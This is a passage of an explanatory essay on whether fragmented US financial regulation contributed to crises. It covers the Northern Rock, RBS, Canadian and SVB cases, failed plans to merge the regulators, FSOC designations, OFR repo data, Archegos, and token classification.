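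The law left no gap in the FSA's oversight of Northern Rock. In June 2007 the FSA approved the bank's risk models, which allowed it to hold less capital, and the bank responded by planning a higher dividend. An internal FSA review later found that responsibility for the bank had passed between three heads of department, two of whom dealt mainly with insurers. The merger that created the FSA had turned some of the divisions between agencies into divisions between its own departments.

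Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) was far larger. It had little capital for its size, relied heavily on short-term borrowing and led the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO as markets were deteriorating. The British government eventually put about £45 billion into the bank. In its 2011 report on the failure, the FSA blamed poor decisions by the bank's managers and its own supervision, which had paid too little attention to capital and liquidity.

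Britain still divided responsibility for banks among three bodies. The FSA supervised them, the Bank of England lent to them in emergencies, and the Treasury decided whether to use public money. A parliamentary committee criticized the lack of clear leadership among the three over Northern Rock. Britain therefore had its own version of the information problem, but the FSA could see both banks' balance sheets and had power over them that it did not use in time.

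Canada's experience seems to suggest that fragmentation did contribute to the crisis. One federal office supervised all of Canada's big banks, which also owned most of the big investment dealers, and none of these banks failed or needed the government to buy a stake. The economic historians Michael Bordo, Angela Redish and Hugh Rockoff partly credit the single overarching regulator. They trace the difference between the two countries to the nineteenth century, when Canada allowed a few banks to open branches nationwide while the United States ended up with thousands of small banks.

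That history makes it difficult to isolate the regulator's effect. Canadian banks also had to limit their total assets to roughly 20 times capital, kept more of the mortgages they made, and had to insure those with small down payments. In a 2009 working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the economists Lev Ratnovski and Rocco Huang compared large banks across rich countries and considered reliance on ordinary deposits the most important factor in the Canadian banks' resilience. The Canadian government also supported lenders by buying about C$69 billion of their insured mortgages.

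Canada did have a crisis in securities markets, where regulation is divided among the provinces. In August 2007 about C$32 billion of asset-backed commercial paper from sponsors other than the big banks froze, and investors waited until 2009 for a restructuring. The banks' federal supervisor did not regulate those sponsors. This is some of the better evidence that regulatory gaps matter, although the damage was small next to the losses in the United States.

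Cross-country studies do not settle the question. In 2006 the IMF economists Martin Čihák and Richard Podpiera found that countries with a single supervisor complied better with international standards for insurance and securities, and that the quality of their supervision was more consistent across industries. Those findings relied on visiting assessors' judgments from before the crisis. After the crisis, Donato Masciandaro, Rosaria Vega Pansini and Marc Quintyn found that countries with more unified supervision had tended to fare worse in it.

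The experience of Britain, Ireland and Iceland doesn't show that unification did harm. All three had single supervisors, but they also had very large banks for the size of their economies. Countries often merge their regulators because finance has become large and complicated, which would leave them more exposed in a crisis with or without a merger. These comparisons don't support the idea that a single regulator is enough protection, but they don't show how the United States would have fared with one.

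### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $200 billion of assets, had a clear lead supervisor when it failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve was the main federal supervisor of both the bank and its parent company. California, which had chartered the bank, also supervised it.

The bank had invested much of its customers' money in long-term government-backed bonds when interest rates were very low. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent is worth about $80 per $100 of face value once new bonds pay 4 percent, because nobody will pay full price for the lower income. Rates rose quickly in 2022, and the bank sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers, most of whom had deposits far above the insurance limit, withdrew $42 billion in one day.

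The danger at Silicon Valley Bank was old and simple, and it was visible in the bank's public accounts. In its April review, the Federal Reserve (2023) put the bank's managers and directors first among the causes of the failure. It also found that its own supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed.

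According to the review, the other cause was a change in supervisory policy that had lowered standards and made examiners less assertive. bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, wrote that the review's most interesting conclusions were also its most nebulous. The review was also partly political, since Michael Barr, who led it, wanted tougher rules, and earlier leaders had set the policy. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* argues that the Federal Reserve should have blamed inflation and its own interest rate increases instead of a 2018 law that eased rules for midsize banks.

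Neither side of that argument says the bank was in a gap between regulators. California's regulator released its own report on May 8, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023), and the two agencies had been working together. The bank's failure shows that a regulator with the necessary facts, full legal power and no doubt about its responsibility can still be too slow, though one failure in 2023 can't establish what caused the 2008 crisis.

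### How much of the claim survives

If Congress had merged all the federal bank supervisors in 2000, Countrywide would have had no friendlier federal regulator to move to. No rival agency could have held up the mortgage guidance, so banks might have had it in early 2006, while they were still making some of the worst loans. A supervisor that could not lose income when banks switched regulators might have treated Washington Mutual and IndyMac more firmly. These would have been real gains, and they all relate to firms choosing weak regulators, which is the version of the fragmentation argument that holds up best.

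But the guidance would still have been voluntary, and the merged agency would probably have trusted banks' own risk management as much as its predecessors and the FSA did. Money market funds would still have had no capital, and the investment banks would still have borrowed overnight. A crisis of some kind would very likely have followed. Fragmentation weakened American supervision, perhaps a good deal for savings banks, and left gaps around swaps and the funding of shadow banks, but the evidence does not support calling it the main cause of the crisis.

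## Why proposals to merge the regulators failed

In *Prior Proposals to Consolidate Federal Financial Regulators*, the legal scholar Elizabeth Brown finds that policymakers in Washington have debated merging the federal bank supervisors in every decade since Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, except the 1950s. She counts only two mergers that happened, in 1989 and 2010, each after a disaster.

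### Six plans

| Plan | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| Hoover Commission, 1949 | Put the FDIC inside the Treasury, which already contained the OCC |
| Hunt Commission, 1971 | Create one supervisor for national banks, one for state banks and one insurer for all deposits |
| Bush Task Group, 1984 | Give national banks to a new Treasury agency, leave state banks and the big international groups to the Federal Reserve, and limit the FDIC mainly to insurance |
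| Clinton administration, 1993 | Move all federal bank supervision into one commission |
| Treasury blueprint, 2008 | Merge the SEC with the CFTC and the OTS with the OCC, then reorganize regulation by objective |
| Senator Dodd's draft, 2009 | Move all federal bank supervision into one agency |

Former president Herbert Hoover's commission wanted fewer agencies reporting separately to the president, to make it clear whom to hold responsible. In 1950 President Truman sent Congress a related plan to transfer the OCC's powers to the Treasury secretary. The American Bankers Association warned that this could lead to nationalized banks, and other critics feared political interference in examinations. Brown lists the Treasury secretary, John Snyder, among the objectors. The Senate rejected the plan that May.

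President Nixon's commission, led by Reed Hunt, covered the regulators in only eight pages of its report. Staff of a House banking subcommittee complained that its plan would keep the old confusion under new names. Congress later adopted much of the commission's other advice, such as lifting caps on interest rates, but ignored its plan for the regulators.

Vice President George Bush led the next attempt, for President Reagan. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, argued in 1984 that a central bank needs to supervise banks directly. The final plan left the Federal Reserve a large role. In March 1985, Volcker (1985) told a House subcommittee that the Federal Reserve's board supported Bush's task group, but Congress still did not act. The Treasury revived many of the proposals in 1991, when Bush was president, and failed again.

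The Clinton plan, which Treasury Secretary Lloyd Bentsen announced in November 1993, had better prospects because the chairmen of both congressional banking committees had sponsored similar bills. A new five-member commission would examine the banks, while the Federal Reserve would keep monetary policy and the FDIC deposit insurance. The Federal Reserve objected at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Seeks Single Overseer of Banks, Thrifts* (1993). The savings banks' lobby liked the idea, the American Bankers Association was lukewarm and the small banks' lobby strongly opposed it.

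In his Senate testimony the following March, Greenspan (1994) asked whether the Federal Reserve could have managed the Mexican debt crisis of 1982 or the 1987 crash without supervising banks. He said its staff needed first-hand experience that they could not get from another agency's reports. The administration had a good reply: the Federal Reserve examined only six of the 25 largest banks at the time, and under the plan it could join the commission's examinations of all the largest ones.

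The Los Angeles Times' *Banking & Finance* (1994) reported that Bentsen shelved the plan in May 1994 after he and Greenspan failed to agree on a compromise. Another Treasury official, Frank Newman, blamed a crowded congressional calendar, which included health care and two other banking bills.

Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson published his blueprint on March 31, 2008, two weeks after the rescue of Bear Stearns. Its long-term design extended the twin peaks model to three regulators: one agency for the solvency of firms with government guarantees, one for business conduct, and the Federal Reserve for the stability of the whole system. The administration had less than ten months left and spent much of that time on rescues.

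Christopher Dodd, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, tried again in November 2009. His draft would have taken bank supervision away from the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, but this was unpopular and he dropped it, according to American Banker. His next version let the Federal Reserve keep supervising only banking groups with more than $50 billion of assets. That would have left many of its twelve regional banks with few or no banks to supervise, and they lobbied against it. In May 2010 the Senate voted 90 to 9 to let the Federal Reserve keep supervising the smaller banks too.

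### The agencies that Congress did abolish

The 1989 merger involved the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), which insured deposits at savings banks. The FDIC had proposed absorbing it in 1983. Hundreds of savings banks then failed, and the FSLIC became insolvent in 1986 and again by 1989. By then, opponents of a merger had little left to protect, and Congress merged the FSLIC into the FDIC.

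The OTS lasted until 2011. From 1995 Congress considered several bills to merge it with the OCC, but savings banks and some of the conglomerates that owned them fought the idea. They feared that their competitors, the national banks, would dominate a merged agency. By 2010 the OTS had lost many of its most powerful clients to failure or takeover, including Washington Mutual, which had supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue.

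The Dodd-Frank Act gave most of the OTS's work to the OCC and the Federal Reserve, but let surviving savings banks keep their charters. The financial crisis made this merger possible partly by discrediting the OTS and partly by removing the firms that would have defended it. The Mercatus Center's *Consolidating Bank Supervisors* points out that the number of agencies still did not fall, because the same law created the CFPB.

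### Committees and donors

Members of Congress are often said to block mergers to protect their committees' power, and this explains the case of the SEC and the CFTC well. The agriculture committees have overseen the CFTC since 1974, and Brown reports that they strongly opposed bills that would have given the banking committees sole oversight of a merged agency. Bills to merge the two agencies failed in 1995 and 2013. Even after the 2008 crisis, the Obama administration only asked the two agencies to harmonize their rules.

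Congressional committees' reluctance to give up jurisdiction is a poor explanation for why proposals to merge the bank regulators failed, because the same two committees, House Financial Services and Senate Banking, oversee all of these regulators and would also oversee a merged agency. That may be why their chairmen were willing to sponsor merger bills in 1993.

The influence of campaign money is harder to assess. Todd Baker, a consultant and Columbia University fellow, told National Mortgage News for *Politics, history, hubris* that lawmakers who supervise an industry attract its contributions and don't want to lose them. This is plausible for the CFTC, but Baker gave no figures. Showing it would require evidence that donations changed members' positions on a merger, since a member from a farm state might defend the CFTC without them.

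In Brookings' *The best way to regulate digital assets*, Timothy Massad, a former CFTC chairman, suggests a way around the problem. The merged agency would have a vice chairman for farm products, metals and energy, whom the agriculture committees would confirm and oversee. If the committees rejected even this, that would suggest they were defending more than farmers' access to a regulator.

### Agencies, banks and states

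The Federal Reserve has been the most effective opponent of mergers. It helped to defeat the plans of 1993 and 2009, and its motives in 1994 went beyond protecting monetary policy. Greenspan's alternative had two federal regulators and gave the Federal Reserve the state banks that the FDIC supervised, which held almost a quarter of all bank assets. He acknowledged that the Federal Reserve did not need these banks for monetary policy or financial stability. He wanted them in order to keep a clear line between state and national charters.

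But the Federal Reserve's opposition cannot explain every failure. It supported the Bush task group in 1985, and that plan died anyway.

Banks disagree about mergers. Large banks deal with many agencies, and Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, complained in 2025 that more than 100 regulators were in its building every day. Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the OCC, said that smaller banks like having a choice, according to Banking Dive. Some worry that a merged agency would focus mainly on the largest banks. However, 52 percent of the 465 senior community bankers surveyed in February 2025 supported merging agencies, according to American Banker's *OCC combines supervision into single unit*.

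None of these plans would have abolished state charters, but Greenspan said a merger could make the state system "an empty shell". State-chartered banks now have a different federal supervisor from national banks. If one federal agency examined both under the same rules, banks would have less reason to choose a state charter, and states might end up with few banks to regulate.

The Clinton plan tried to prevent that. The new commission would not have examined small state banks that their states had already examined. It would have charged state banks nothing on their first $1 billion of assets and no more than half the national banks' rate on the rest. A state bank with $800 million of assets would have paid no fee, while a national bank of the same size would have paid on the full amount. State charters would therefore have kept an advantage, but the plan's opponents were not persuaded.

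All these groups found a merger easier to block because its benefits looked small. The OCC's head, Eugene Ludwig, claimed that the Clinton plan would save the government $150 million to $200 million a year, but did not show his calculations. The Congressional Budget Office expected any savings to be "quite small". Konrad Alt, who spent two years on the legislation as a Senate aide, said that the case for reform was logical but not urgent. This lack of urgency explains the failed proposals better than any single lobby does. Those who expected to lose from a merger fought hard, while most of those who might have gained barely noticed, and this changed only after a catastrophe.

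### The case for several regulators

There are also good reasons to keep more than one regulator. Greenspan argued that people blame a supervisor when a bank fails but seldom praise it for allowing a loan that helps a business grow. A single supervisor will therefore tend to become too strict. If it decides that lending to new restaurants is too risky, every bank in the country has to stop, and nobody finds out whether the decision was a mistake. With two supervisors, some banks can carry on lending, and their results will show whether the loans were too risky.

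Several agencies may also be harder for an industry to capture. The Justice Department warned in the 1970s that a single agency responsible for everything would often become protective of the firms it regulated. And agencies with different jobs notice different things. The FDIC has to pay when a bank fails, for example, while the Federal Reserve worries about a shortage of credit. Kenneth Guenther of the small banks' lobby said in 1993 that "three separate pairs of eyes" could be very useful, and noted that savings banks had a single regulator during the scandals of the 1980s.

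The usual objection to having several regulators is that they compete for firms to regulate, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Jeffrey Bucher, a Federal Reserve governor, made this argument to the Senate in 1975, more than thirty years before Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS).

Letting a bank choose its regulator is different from having two regulators examine it, though both sides tend to treat them as the same. A bank can leave a strict regulator if it has a choice, but not if both regulators examine it. Greenspan's plan would have kept the choice but removed much of the overlap, by giving each banking group a single federal regulator for its banks and ending FDIC examinations of healthy ones. In the study of alternating examiners described earlier, federal examiners were stricter than state ones with the same banks, so a bank that can choose its regulator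 may well find an easier one. Banks value the choice and complain about the overlap, but this finding is a reason to worry only about the choice.

### Coordination without a merger

In late 2024, news reports said Donald Trump's transition team was considering mergers, including a plan to abolish the FDIC and move deposit insurance to the Treasury. Peter Conti-Brown, a historian of financial regulation, said he would bet against any of the three main bank regulators being eliminated. By March 2025, Treasury officials had concluded they probably could not merge the agencies without Congress, according to Semafor's *Treasury’s play for regulatory control puts it on collision course with Fed* (2025).

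The banking analyst Karen Petrou wrote for Federal Financial Analytics that bank regulation could also be consolidated without changing the law, if one part of the government took charge of policy at all the agencies. She thought Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had chosen this course. He chairs FSOC, the council of regulators that Congress created in 2010 instead of a merger, but he can't use it to give the agencies orders. The president has also directed independent agencies to send their rules, including the Federal Reserve's rules on bank supervision, to the White House for review.

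The agencies have since moved in the same direction. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC briefed the council on their efforts to simplify supervision, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). A week later the Federal Reserve announced it would reorganize its supervision into five regions and raise the size at which banks face tougher standards, as Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. The OCC had already combined its units for large, midsize and community banks.

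The SEC and the CFTC have similarly chosen to coordinate rather than merge. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in September 2025 that the aim was harmonization and that a merger "would be up to Congress" (ThinkAdvisor, *SEC Chief Dismisses Talk of Merger With CFTC*, 2025). In March 2026 the two agencies signed an agreement to replace one from 2018, and launched a joint programme to align their rules (Riely, Boyle and colleagues, *SEC and CFTC Enter Historic Memorandum of Understanding, Launch Joint Harmonization Initiative*, 2026).

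Coordination can speed up joint rules, but Norbert Michel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that banks still answer to the same agencies. Coordination also carries one of the dangers that Greenspan saw in a single regulator. If the Treasury persuades every agency to relax a rule that turns out to be important, no bank will still be following it. Aaron Klein, a former Treasury official, distinguished merging regulators from putting them under political control. Congress could create a single regulator independent of the White House, and a president can control many separate ones.

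### The president's power to dismiss regulators

That kind of control became much easier on June 29, 2026, when the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by 6 votes to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Since 1935, that precedent had let Congress stop presidents from firing the members of many independent commissions without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The case concerned the Federal Trade Commission, but the president can now probably fire the members of dozens of similar agencies without giving a reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The reasoning appears to cover the SEC and the CFTC, which write binding rules and bring cases in court.

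The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by 5 votes to 4, it upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal without cause, according to the Troutman Energy Report's *Supreme Court Ends For-Cause Removal Protections for Members of Independent Federal Agencies* (2026). The majority relied on the Federal Reserve's distinct history. But the Federal Reserve also writes rules for banks and punishes violations, much as other agencies do in their own fields. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* (2026) notes that the Court left open how far the Federal Reserve may use such executive power while its governors have this protection.

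The rulings weaken the case for having several regulators. Separate agencies still have their own staff and examiners, who may disagree with each other. But if the president can dismiss the leaders of most agencies, those agencies are less likely to act on a disagreement that matters to the White House. The Federal Reserve is the main exception, which changes the old argument about where to put a merged bank supervisor. Supervision inside the Federal Reserve might keep some independence, while a new commission like the one Bentsen wanted probably would not. In the 2025 survey, 93 percent of community bankers said that agencies such as the Federal Reserve and the FDIC should stay independent of the executive branch.

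Congress could still change the structure. In 2016 GAO urged it to consider merging bank supervisors, combining oversight of securities and derivatives, and moving more consumer protection to the CFPB. In February 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as partly addressed. It cited progress from two laws, neither of which merged agencies or moved powers between them. One lets the SEC and the CFTC pay for a joint advisory committee, and the other requires federal officials to seek agreement with state insurance regulators before taking positions in international talks.

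## The Office of Financial Research and the council meant to close the gaps

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 left most of the agencies separate and added two bodies to connect them. The heads of the agencies meet in the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) to look for risks to the whole financial system. The Office of Financial Research (OFR), inside the Treasury, collects and studies data for the council. Congress hoped the two bodies would notice another AIG or another run on repo in time.

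### Who votes

FSOC has ten voting members. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the other nine are the heads of the Federal Reserve, OCC, FDIC, SEC, CFTC, CFPB, National Credit Union Administration and Federal Housing Finance Agency, plus an insurance expert whom the president appoints. The directors of the OFR and the Federal Insurance Office attend without a vote, as do three state regulators, one each for insurance, banking and securities.

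The U.S. Code requires the council to identify gaps in regulation that could threaten financial stability. Its strongest power is to designate a nonbank financial company for Federal Reserve supervision. The Federal Reserve can then set capital requirements for the whole group, which is roughly what Finn of the OTS said a supervisor of AIG had needed.

By law, the council can designate a company if its financial distress, or the nature of its business, could threaten the stability of the United States. According to the eCFR, the government's online rulebook, designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the serving members, or seven votes when all ten seats are filled. The Treasury secretary, as chair, must be one of those voting in favor and so has a veto.

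### Four designations

| Company | Designated | Released | How it got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm | July 2013 | June 2016 | It sold more than half its assets |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council found that it had shrunk and cut its riskier business |
| Prudential Financial, an insurer | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council decided that it was no longer a threat |
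| MetLife, an insurer | December 2014 | March 2016 | It won in court |

MetLife sued over its designation in January 2015. The council had considered who would be hurt if the insurer fell into serious trouble, but MetLife argued that it should first have considered how likely such trouble was. Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington agreed, because the council had promised in its 2012 guidance to consider a company's vulnerability. She also faulted the council for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife, and for assuming, without making an estimate, that other firms would suffer large losses.

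The Obama administration appealed, but the Trump administration and MetLife agreed to drop the case in January 2018, so no appeals court decided whether Collyer was right.

GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can work. It had relied heavily on commercial paper, and by the time the council lifted its designation, it had much less short-term debt and fewer ties to big banks. Escaping Federal Reserve supervision was one reason to shrink, but General Electric's shareholders also wanted the parent company to return to manufacturing, so designation only partly explains the change.

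### The guidance changes with the president

The council rewrote its guidance in 2019. Under the new version, it would first address a risky activity across all firms, usually by asking the agency that regulates the activity to act, and would designate a single company only if that failed. Before designating a company, it would also have to estimate how likely the company was to get into financial trouble and show that the benefits of designation exceeded the costs.

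The Financial Stability Oversight Council (2023) dropped those conditions under President Biden. In March 2026 it proposed restoring most of the 2019 approach, which would "lengthen and narrow the path to designation", according to the law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). The council had still not finalized the proposal in July, according to the Treasury Department's *READOUT* (2026).

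Focusing on activities can keep a risky business from moving from one firm to another. If the Federal Reserve makes one insurer stop lending out its bonds to fund risky investments, another insurer can take over the business, whereas a rule for all insurers stops both. The Investment Company Institute's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026) welcomed the proposal, though the institute's members are investment funds that would rather avoid designation. However, this approach needs a regulator with power over the activity, and no regulator had such power over AIG's swaps.

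The cost test is sensible in principle but hard to use. Suppose designation would cost a company $100 million a year, and its failure would cost everyone else $50 billion. Designation is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of failure in any year by more than 0.2 percentage points. In 2006 AIG had one of the highest credit ratings in the country, and a reasonable estimate of its chance of failing in a given year might have been below 0.2%, so a council that had to pass this test could easily have decided not to designate it.

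The council has not designated a company under any version of the guidance since MetLife, more than a decade ago. CIGFO, a joint body of inspectors general, found in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the committee responsible for designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required a meeting every quarter. The council explained that it had no company to consider and that two other committees were watching for risks. The inspectors accepted this explanation and suggested changing the charter.

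### Recommendations without orders

Designation is little help when a risk comes from a whole market. In that case FSOC "can recommend but not compel action", as GAO put it in 2016. For example, it can ask the SEC to tighten a rule, but the SEC may refuse as long as it explains why. GAO asked Congress to consider matching the council's powers to its mission. By February 2026 nobody had introduced a bill to do so.

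FSOC's pressure moved a reluctant SEC to tighten its rules for money market funds, but the resulting rule didn't solve the problem. In August 2012 the SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, gave up on tougher rules because three of the five commissioners opposed them. That November FSOC published its own proposals and threatened to recommend them formally. In 2014 the SEC required funds that held corporate debt and served large investors to let their share price move instead of keeping it at $1. Investors ran from those funds anyway in March 2020, and the Federal Reserve had to step in again.

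### A code for every company

Fees from the largest banks fund the OFR, which has a research centre, a data centre and a technology centre. Its director can subpoena data from financial companies, and a court can enforce the subpoena. Under the U.S. Code, the director must first find in writing that the office needs the data and must coordinate with the company's main regulator. For its large collections of repo data, the OFR has issued rules instead of using subpoenas.

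The office also promotes the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for each company or fund that trades. When Lehman Brothers failed, it consisted of thousands of legal entities. A trading partner might have recorded the same subsidiary as "LBIE" in one system and "Lehman Bros Intl" in another, while similar names could belong to different companies. With a common code, a computer can add up everything one company owes a bank, and can use linked ownership records to extend the total to the company's whole group.

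The number of codes worldwide rose from just under 2 million in fiscal 2021 to almost 3.1 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. But a code helps regulators only if their reporting forms include a field for it. In 2022 Congress told the main financial agencies to adopt common data standards that include such an identifier within two years. They issued the final rule in June 2026, about eighteen months late.

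### The unseen part of the repo market

The Office of Financial Research can now measure the repo market, whose size no regulator knew in 2008. The office's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025) estimates that the market totaled $12.6 trillion in the third quarter of 2025.

| Type of repo | Average outstanding | Detailed data start |
|---|---|---|
| A bank, BNY, handles the cash and collateral for both sides | $3.1 trillion | 2015 |
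| A clearing house stands between the two sides | $4.4 trillion | 2018 |
| Two firms deal privately | $5.0 trillion | December 2024, then more firms in July 2025 |

The private part of the repo market was the hardest to see and in some ways the most dangerous. It accounted for 95 percent of dealers' repo loans against riskier collateral, such as corporate debt and asset-backed securities, and hedge funds borrowed heavily in it. The 1998 crisis at Long-Term Capital Management showed the danger, since the fund traded repo with 75 firms, many of which reportedly did not know how much it had borrowed elsewhere. The Office of Financial Research's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024) cites that case to justify requiring large dealers and other big participants to report their private repo trades daily.

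Suppose a hedge fund borrows $2 billion from each of ten dealers. Before the rule, an examiner at one dealer could see only that dealer's $2 billion loan, and the fund's manager might report its total borrowing to the SEC weeks after the quarter ended. The OFR now receives data on all ten loans, including the names of both parties, the interest rate, the term and the collateral. Within days, it can add up the $20 billion and check whether all the loans fall due on the same day.

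FSOC first asked for a permanent collection in 2016, but the complete data arrived nine years later and cover only repo. Vigna (2026) warns in *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into the nonbank black box* that the Federal Reserve still has a limited view of private credit, even as banks lend more to it.

### Hedge funds and Treasury debt in March 2020

Many hedge funds that borrow in the repo market use the money for the Treasury basis trade. A fund buys Treasury bonds and sells futures that commit it to deliver them later at a slightly higher price. It might buy $100 million of bonds with $98 million of repo loans and $2 million of its own money, then make $100,000 after costs when it delivers them three months later. That profit is 0.1 percent of the value of the bonds but 5 percent of the fund's own money.

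The profit is nearly certain if the fund can wait. But if the bonds fall by $1 million more than the futures in the meantime, the fund has lost half its money on paper. Its lenders may then want more collateral or refuse to renew the loans. If they do, the fund has to sell its bonds into a falling market, much as shadow banks did in 2008.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors around the world sold Treasury bonds to raise cash. Bond prices dropped sharply, although a panic normally pushes them up, and hedge funds began to unwind the trade. The Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of Treasury debt within a month to steady the market.

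Nobody could tell at the time how much of the selling came from hedge funds, because much of their borrowing was in private repo. In July 2020 Daniel Barth and Jay Kahn, economists at the OFR, judged that hedge fund selling was probably more a consequence of the turmoil than its main cause. Foreign central banks and bond funds were also selling heavily. The missing data left officials guessing whether they needed to worry about a few dozen funds or everybody, but it did not cause the crisis.

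Dodd-Frank allowed the SEC to collect confidential reports on hedge funds through Form PF. Large funds had up to 60 days after the end of each quarter to file, so a report on positions at the end of March 2020 could arrive at the end of May, long after the Federal Reserve had acted.

In 2023 the SEC told large hedge funds to report some emergencies, such as very large losses, within 72 hours. In February 2024 the SEC and the CFTC agreed on a longer form. Fund managers objected to the cost and the risk of leaks, and Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who voted against both changes, argued that the agency had not shown it needed so much detail. The emergency reports went ahead, but the agencies have repeatedly postponed the longer form. In September 2025 they delayed it for another year.

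The SEC also tried to make some of the most active hedge funds in the Treasury market register as dealers. A federal judge in Texas threw out that rule in November 2024, after fund managers sued.

### Archegos

Archegos Capital Management was a family office that invested the money of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager, and his family. By March 2021 it had about $36 billion of capital and $160 billion of positions, most of them swaps on the shares of a few media and technology companies. It had spread the swaps over at least half a dozen banks, and none of them knew the total size of its positions.

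Suppose an investor with $3 billion enters into swaps with six banks, each on $5 billion of the same company's shares. The investor gives each bank $500 million as collateral. Each bank buys $5 billion of the shares so it can pay the investor if the price rises.

If the shares fall by 20 percent, the investor owes each bank $1 billion but has no more money. Each bank keeps the $500 million in collateral but is still $500 million short. It had thought it could sell its $5 billion of shares over a few days. Instead, it finds that five other banks are selling the same shares, $30 billion in all, and it loses far more. If it had known about the other five, it would probably have asked for much more collateral at the start or refused the deal.

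One of Archegos's largest positions was in the media company ViacomCBS, which announced on March 22, 2021 that it would sell new shares. The share price fell quickly, and within days Archegos could not pay its banks. Goldman Sachs sold early and lost little. Together the banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse, about $2.9 billion at Nomura, $911 million at Morgan Stanley and about $860 million at UBS.

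Several official reports might seem likely to have revealed the problem, but in March 2021 none of them did.

| Report | Why it missed Archegos's swaps |
|---|---|
| Form PF | Family offices don't have to file it |
| Quarterly list of a large investor's shares | It doesn't include swaps, and it can arrive 45 days after the quarter ends |
| Public notice of a stake above 5 percent | Swaps that pay only cash generally don't count |
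| OFR repo data | Swaps are not repo |
| Swap trades reported to the SEC | Reporting began in November 2021 |

In 2010, Dodd-Frank required a reporting system for swaps on company shares that would have shown Archegos's whole position. The SEC took eleven years to get it running, and it started eight months after Archegos collapsed. Dealers now report each swap with the parties' identity codes, so the SEC can add up one investor's trades across banks, but the banks can't see each other's trades. In December 2021 the SEC proposed requiring investors to publicly disclose very large swap positions, which would have warned the banks too, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

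Better data might not have been enough, because Credit Suisse did not act on what it already knew about its own share of the risk. It alone had more than $20 billion of positions with Archegos, and for many of the swaps it had accepted collateral of just 7.5 percent. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which investigated for the bank's board, found that managers had known for months that Archegos was over its risk limits and had not forced it to cut back. More careful banks had a better excuse, since they could not see Archegos's total positions across all its banks. Archegos also lied to its banks about how concentrated its investments were, and a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024.

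### Shrinking the data office

The OFR has grown and shrunk with changes of president. It began a large round of layoffs in Trump's first term, as American Banker's *Pink slips coming for major portion of Dodd-Frank agency staff* reported, and rebuilt its staff under Biden. Its budget documents give these figures:

| Fiscal year | Spending | Staff (full-time equivalent) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $70.5 million | 111 |
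| 2023 | $98.9 million | 134 |
| 2024 | $119.1 million | 162 |
| 2025 | $100.5 million | 189 |
| 2026 (estimate) | $85.5 million | 72 |
| 2027 (estimate) | $62.0 million | 72 |

The staff figure for 2025 is an average. The office had 205 employees in January 2025 and 109 by the end of September, according to GARP (2026), an association of risk managers. The 2026 budget includes severance pay and other one-off layoff costs, and nearly all the drop in spending the following year comes from those costs ending.

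Republicans in Congress had tried to go further in 2025 and effectively abolish the office in that year's budget bill, arguing that it duplicated work FSOC could do itself. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision could not be part of the bill. The complaint had some basis, because GAO warned in 2016 that the OFR and the Federal Reserve were building similar risk-monitoring tools without coordinating properly. The two began regular meetings in 2017, and GAO closed its recommendation. The cuts don't save taxpayers money, since banks pay for the office. More than 50 former officials and academics, including former Federal Reserve chairs, signed a letter opposing the cuts.

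The office was designed to be fairly independent. The president appoints its director for six years with the Senate's approval, and the director can testify to Congress without clearing it with anyone. These protections mean less when no one holds the job permanently. In December 2025 Lincoln Foran was "performing the duties of the Director", according to the minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2025), and no director of the office is listed among the members who attended the council's meetings in July or September 2026.

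In March 2026 the OFR told its remaining staff that it would cut their number from about 100 to about 70, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). It had already closed a shared computer system meant to let all of FSOC's agencies analyse data together. Eight months after the office finally began receiving reports on the whole repo market, its data team was down to a few people, according to a current and a former employee.

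## Whether a crypto token is a security or a commodity

FSOC has no power to decide which agency regulates a new product. When crypto tokens appeared, the SEC and the CFTC had to fit them into the same categories that had caused so much trouble with index futures. A token is a digital unit that people own and trade on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep. People use some tokens as money and others to pay for a service, and some tokens exist mainly to raise cash for their creators.

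This classification matters more for tokens than it did for index futures, which would have had a regulator whichever agency won jurisdiction. If a token is a security, its seller must register the offering with the SEC or find an exemption, and platforms that trade it must also register. If it is only a commodity, the CFTC can pursue fraud, but no federal agency writes the rules for spot trading in it.

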